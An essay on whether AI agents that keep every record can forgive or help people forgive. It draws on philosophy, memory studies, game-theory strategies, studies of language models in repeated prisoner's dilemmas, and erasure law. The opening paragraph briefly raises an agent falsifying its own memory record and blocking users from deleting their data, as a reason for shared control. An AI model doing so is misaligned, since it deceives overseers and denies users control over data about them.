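DeChant warns against giving an agent sole control of its memory, because it could falsify its own record and its users couldn't delete what it knew about them. Sharing control and keeping a protected log is safer and more orderly. It makes the agent's memory less like a person's, but that may be better for an assistant. The elder sister needs to be able to correct her assistant's memory of the quarrel when it's wrong, even though she couldn't do the same to her sister's.

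## Forgiveness by agents that keep every record

Most philosophers who write about forgiveness think nobody can forgive a wrong without remembering it. If forgiving instead required forgetting, an agent that keeps every record couldn't forgive, and it might also make forgiveness harder for the people who rely on it. For example, two sisters may have made up long ago after a quarrel over a house, but the elder one's AI assistant can still reproduce every message from it.

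### Why forgetting isn't forgiving

On the standard account, a person forgives someone who wronged her by giving up her resentment toward him while still believing that what he did was wrong. L'Hote argues in *Memory and the Scope of Personal Forgiveness* that losing the memory of the wrong can't bring about forgiveness. If it could, an attacker who hit his victim hard enough to cause amnesia would have her forgiveness at once, while a gentler attacker would have to wait.

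Other ways of losing anger also fall short of forgiveness. The elder sister might decide that "greedy" was a trivial insult, that her sister was too upset to help it, or that it was a fair description. She might be right, but then she would have concluded that there was nothing to forgive. L'Hote cites the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who adds that somebody who thinks "you really can't expect any better of her" has only lowered their opinion of the wrongdoer.

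L'Hote therefore proposes that a forgiver must have the wrong consciously in mind when her attitude changes, though she only needs to know that it happened, not relive it. The rule allows people with SDAM to forgive, and it wouldn't exclude an agent merely for having learned of the wrong from a log.

One objection is that people who keep going over a wrong have usually not forgiven it. The philosopher Jeffrey Blustein infers that forgiving requires making the memory less accessible. L'Hote replies that the obstacle is the feeling that usually comes with such memories. A philosopher who uses a friend's broken promise as an example in her work might think about it every week and bear him no grudge. Nima Veiseh, who has HSAM, has said that since he can't forget, he needs "to learn to genuinely forgive".

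It is harder to say how much a forgiver must remember. L'Hote imagines Martin, who remembers his father shoving him but has forgotten being locked in a closet. If Martin can forgive only what he remembers completely and accurately, he can forgive very little. If he needs to know only that his father wronged him somehow, he may forgive things that would enrage him if he learned of them. L'Hote thinks the answer is somewhere between these but doesn't say where. An exact archive would reduce this problem for the elder sister, because she could read the messages and know what she was forgiving. She might, however, find something worse than she remembered.

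### Covering up a wrong

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), distinguishes two religious pictures of forgiveness. In one, God blots out a sin completely. In the other, He covers it up, so that it is still there but no longer counts. Margalit prefers the second for human beings. When people forgive, they can't decide to forget the injury, but they can decide to stop treating it as a reason for how they behave towards the person who caused it.

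For Margalit, the decision to forgive only begins the process. The resentment may take much longer to fade, and by the end the forgiver may have forgotten the injury, or forgotten that it once mattered to her. Forgetting can therefore result from forgiving without being how a person forgives.

Caravà and McCarroll, in *Forgiving Unbound*, give forgetting a larger role in forgiveness. They start from two arguments that seem to conflict. The first is that a forgiver should lose her memories of the wrong completely, because they can always bring the anger back. The second is that without those memories she could no longer recognise that anyone had wronged her. They conclude that she should keep the gist of what happened and deliberately forget its emotional details, including how she felt at the time.

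They also think that people do part of this work with objects. Someone may put a former friend's photograph in the attic, or give away the shirt she was wearing when a thief robbed her, so that fewer things remind her of the event. Objects can also have the opposite effect. Caravà and McCarroll describe a thought experiment by Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts, in which a woman keeps a diary of how badly her parents treated her. Without the diary, she would feel resentment less often and might even forget the bad relationship.

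The assistant's archive could work like that diary if the assistant kept bringing up the quarrel. The elder sister could prevent this without deleting anything by telling the assistant not to mention the quarrel. She would then be covering up the wrong, much as Margalit recommends.

### Release from the past, and the refusal of it

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that people need forgiveness because they cannot undo what they have done or foresee all its consequences. Unless others released them from those consequences, she thought, people would remain tied to a single deed forever. She contrasted forgiveness with revenge, which only reacts to the first wrong and so keeps both sides caught up in it. Arendt's forgiver still knows about the deed, and forgives it for the sake of the person who did it.

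Ricoeur took up this idea under the title "difficult forgiveness". In his view, the forgiver separates the agent from the act, in effect telling the wrongdoer that he is better than what he did. Jacques Derrida had objected that anyone who forgives a wrongdoer because he has changed is no longer forgiving the guilty man. Ricoeur answered that the man who did the deed was always capable of acting differently, and that forgiveness appeals to this capacity. His answer depends on numerical identity, because the person forgiven must be the one who did the wrong, however much his self-conception has changed. Amnesty only resembles forgiveness, since the state can forbid people to mention a crime even if no one has asked for or granted forgiveness.

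Jean Améry, an Austrian-born writer who survived torture by the SS and imprisonment in Auschwitz, defended resentment in a 1966 essay. He knew that wounds heal with time and that societies move on, but he thought this natural process had no moral authority. He wanted the wrongdoer to face the deed and wish, as the victim does, that it had never happened. His example was Wajs, an SS man who had beaten him with a shovel handle. Améry believed that Wajs understood the moral truth of his crimes when he stood before a firing squad. He thought that in that moment he was no longer alone with what Wajs had done.

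Améry condemned forgiveness given under social pressure. His argument is strongest for crimes like those he suffered, and few people would apply it to an insult over a house sale. But it is a good reason not to let a wrongdoer or an automatic deletion date determine whether the record of a serious wrong survives.

### What people remember after forgiving

Experiments can test whether people who forgive also forget. In *‘Forgiving you is hard, but forgetting seems easy’* (2014), Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod asked 30 students to imagine themselves as the victims of 40 wrongs and say which they would forgive. In one scenario, a professor wrongly disbelieves a student's denial of plagiarism, the university expels her, and the professor later tries to get her reinstated.

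A week or two later, each student learned to link 24 of these scenarios, half of them forgiven, to unrelated cue words. The students then saw some of the cues 16 times each. For a third of the scenarios they had to recall the story, and for another third they had to keep it out of mind. They didn't practise the remaining third. In the final test, they tried to recall all 24 scenarios.

The students recalled 61% of the forgiven scenarios they hadn't practised, but 38% of those they had kept out of mind. For unforgiven scenarios, the figures were 63% and 62%. Each student had four forgiven scenarios to keep out of mind, so the drop is about one scenario per student.

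The students recalled unpractised scenarios about equally well whether or not they had forgiven the wrongs in them. Forgiveness seems to have helped them forget only when they were trying to. Suppressing a scenario didn't make them more forgiving. But the students chose which wrongs to forgive, and they rated the unforgiven ones as much more serious (6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.0), so the result may only show that serious wrongs are harder to suppress. The scenarios were also hypothetical.

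How people forgive may affect how much they forget. *Forgive and Forget* (Lichtenfeld, Buechner et al., 2015) found that people who had emotionally forgiven a wrongdoer forgot more of that person's bad traits connected with the offence than people who had only decided to forgive.

Research on real wrongs suggests the opposite. *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,479 people, who recalled wrongs they had or hadn't forgiven and rated their memories. Forgiven wrongs felt less negative and less intense, but people remembered them just as vividly and in as much detail. People also thought and talked about both kinds equally often, according to *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories* (Dolan, 2025). They judged forgiven acts slightly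 less wrong, but this didn't account for the difference in feeling.

These studies may underestimate forgetting, because participants had to begin by recalling a wrong. If forgiving had led some of them to forget a wrong entirely, they couldn't have chosen it. They also rated their own memories, and nobody checked whether the details were right.

*Memories of forgiven wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two more studies with 1,007 people, whether or not the wrongdoer was close to them and whether or not the wrong was severe. People who had forgiven also remembered the event as having felt just as bad at the time. This is hard to reconcile with Caravà and McCarroll's view that a forgiver should forget how she felt. These people seem to have remembered their anger without feeling it again as strongly.

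In *Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative*, Wu, Broom and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of how the feeling changes. Participants in a brain scanner saw 90 pictures, two-thirds of them unpleasant, and were told that two strangers had chosen the pictures for them. One stranger then apologised, blaming a hard day at work, while the other claimed to have chosen more or less at random. When participants saw the unpleasant pictures again, they tried to forgive the first stranger for choosing them, but only looked at the ones the second had chosen.

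By the next day, people's distress at the forgiven stranger's pictures had fallen more than their distress at the other stranger's. When a picture upset people less than it had while they were forgiving, activity in two brain regions was more similar to what it had been then. One region helps people think about other minds, and the other is important for episodic memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that people "forgive and update", adding what they have learned about the wrongdoer to their memory of the act.

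That fits the other findings on emotion, but participants forgave only the stranger who apologised, so the apology may have made the difference. Of the 37 people who finished, 14 doubted that the strangers were real, and the main results come from the other 23.

### Forgiveness as a strategy

In game theory, "forgiveness" requires no feelings. Suppose two AI agents exchange data every night, and each can either send its share (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single exchange, each agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the exchange repeats with no known end, cooperating can earn an agent a higher total score than defecting, because each agent can respond to what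 the other did.

The strategy called tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. But it copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two agents use it, and in round 2 agent B tries to send its data but the connection fails:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
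| Agent A | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Agent B | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

After that one mistake, the agents take turns scoring 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 instead of 3, until another mistake interrupts the pattern. The second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If rare mistakes happen at random, the agents spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible situations over the long run, and average only (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

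Generous tit for tat avoids most of this by sometimes cooperating after the other agent has defected. Per Molander worked out how often it could safely do so in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the strategy well known in 1992. When mistakes are rare and the game is long, the highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

A player scores T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 when both cooperate, P = 1 when both defect, and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector.

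The first limit prevents an agent from gaining by a single defection. An agent that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round the other retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the first agent then loses 3. Defecting therefore yields no net gain on average if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. The second limit applies to an agent that always defects, which averages 5q + 1(1 − q) per round. That average is at most 3 if q is at most 1/2. Both limits must hold, so generous tit for tat should forgive one defection in three. At that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents forgives a defection.

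The amount an agent remembers doesn't determine how forgiving it is. Tit for tat needs to remember only the other agent's last move. Grim trigger, a much harsher strategy, cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs to remember only whether the other agent has ever defected. Contrite tit for tat uses slightly more memory to end a feud without any generosity. An agent using it that defects by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn, which requires keeping track of who was at fault.

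### What the strategy leaves out

An agent playing generous tit for tat forgives defections at random, at a rate its designers set before anyone has defected. It treats a failed connection and a deliberate betrayal alike, makes no judgement that the other did wrong, and has no resentment to give up. L'Hote argues that a person can be prepared to forgive a wrong but cannot forgive it in advance, because there is nothing yet to forgive. On that view, setting the rate in advance makes the agent at most prepared to forgive.

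Better records might leave an agent with less to forgive. If agent A could check the network log and see that the connection had failed, it would have a reason to excuse B. On the standard account, excusing someone isn't forgiving them, but it would end the feud just as well, and sooner than waiting for a favorable random number.

Margalit's account comes closer to what an agent without resentment could do. The agent could record that another had deliberately broken an agreement, classify this as a wrong, and stop counting it against the other after an apology. This policy would respond to reasons and still recognize the act as wrong. It still wouldn't be forgiveness for Caravà and McCarroll, who define forgiveness partly as overcoming negative emotions, and Margalit too expects a person's feelings to follow her decision eventually. It may be clearer to say that the agent has stopped holding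 the act against the other, which is often what people dealing with the agent need to know.

An agent can't forgive on its user's behalf either. If the elder sister's assistant stopped mentioning the insult, the younger sister would hear less about it, but the elder could still be just as angry.

Language models can retaliate without being programmed with a strategy. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After another player defected once and then went back to cooperating, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, as grim trigger would. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

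In the same year, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from three companies in tournaments of the game. Google's Gemini models punished defectors and exploited cooperators. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lost them many points, and Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after another player had exploited it. All of them had access to earlier moves, so the differences must have come mainly from how they used that history. The models in both studies are now old, and a game with two possible moves is very different from an agent's work with the same people over years.

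### People whom machines remember

Forgiveness also matters to the people in an agent's records. The philosopher Rima Basu argued in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) that people can have a moral duty to forget things about one another. Someone trying to change will find it harder if everyone keeps treating her as the person she used to be.

One objection to a duty to forget is that people can't forget at will, and nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. But people can stop bringing something up or decline to look for it. The objection is weaker for companies that build AI agents, because they can choose what the agents store and mention.

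In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that digital storage had made remembering the default. He gave the example of Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard searched for Feldmar's name online, found an article in which he mentioned having taken LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people should give each file an expiry date when they save it, after which the computer would delete it. He knew this wouldn't stop a determined person from making copies, but he wanted people to think about how long they needed to keep things.

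Expiry dates would have suited Feldmar, whose drug use was decades old and had wronged nobody at the border. They are less suitable for serious wrongs, because the date arrives whether or not the wrongdoer has acknowledged anything. Améry thought time should not be allowed to work this way.

European law gives people some control over records about them. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Google searches for his name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. The court held that Google had to remove the links from the results for his name, but that the newspaper could keep the notices online.

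The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, includes a right to erasure. People can have their data deleted if, for example, an organisation no longer needs it, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, so a wrongdoer can't simply use it to destroy evidence his victim needs in court. It doesn't depend on whether the wrongdoer is sorry or whether the victim has forgiven him.

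The regulation may cover a model's weights as well as an agent's archive, since the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. But erasing a person's data from the weights would be much harder than deleting it from the archive.

The regulation also exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so the younger sister probably couldn't use it to make the elder delete their old messages. She might have a claim against the company that runs the assistant, but the elder sister has an interest in keeping her own correspondence. The younger sister could more easily ask the elder to delete the messages, and the elder could say no without taking back her forgiveness.
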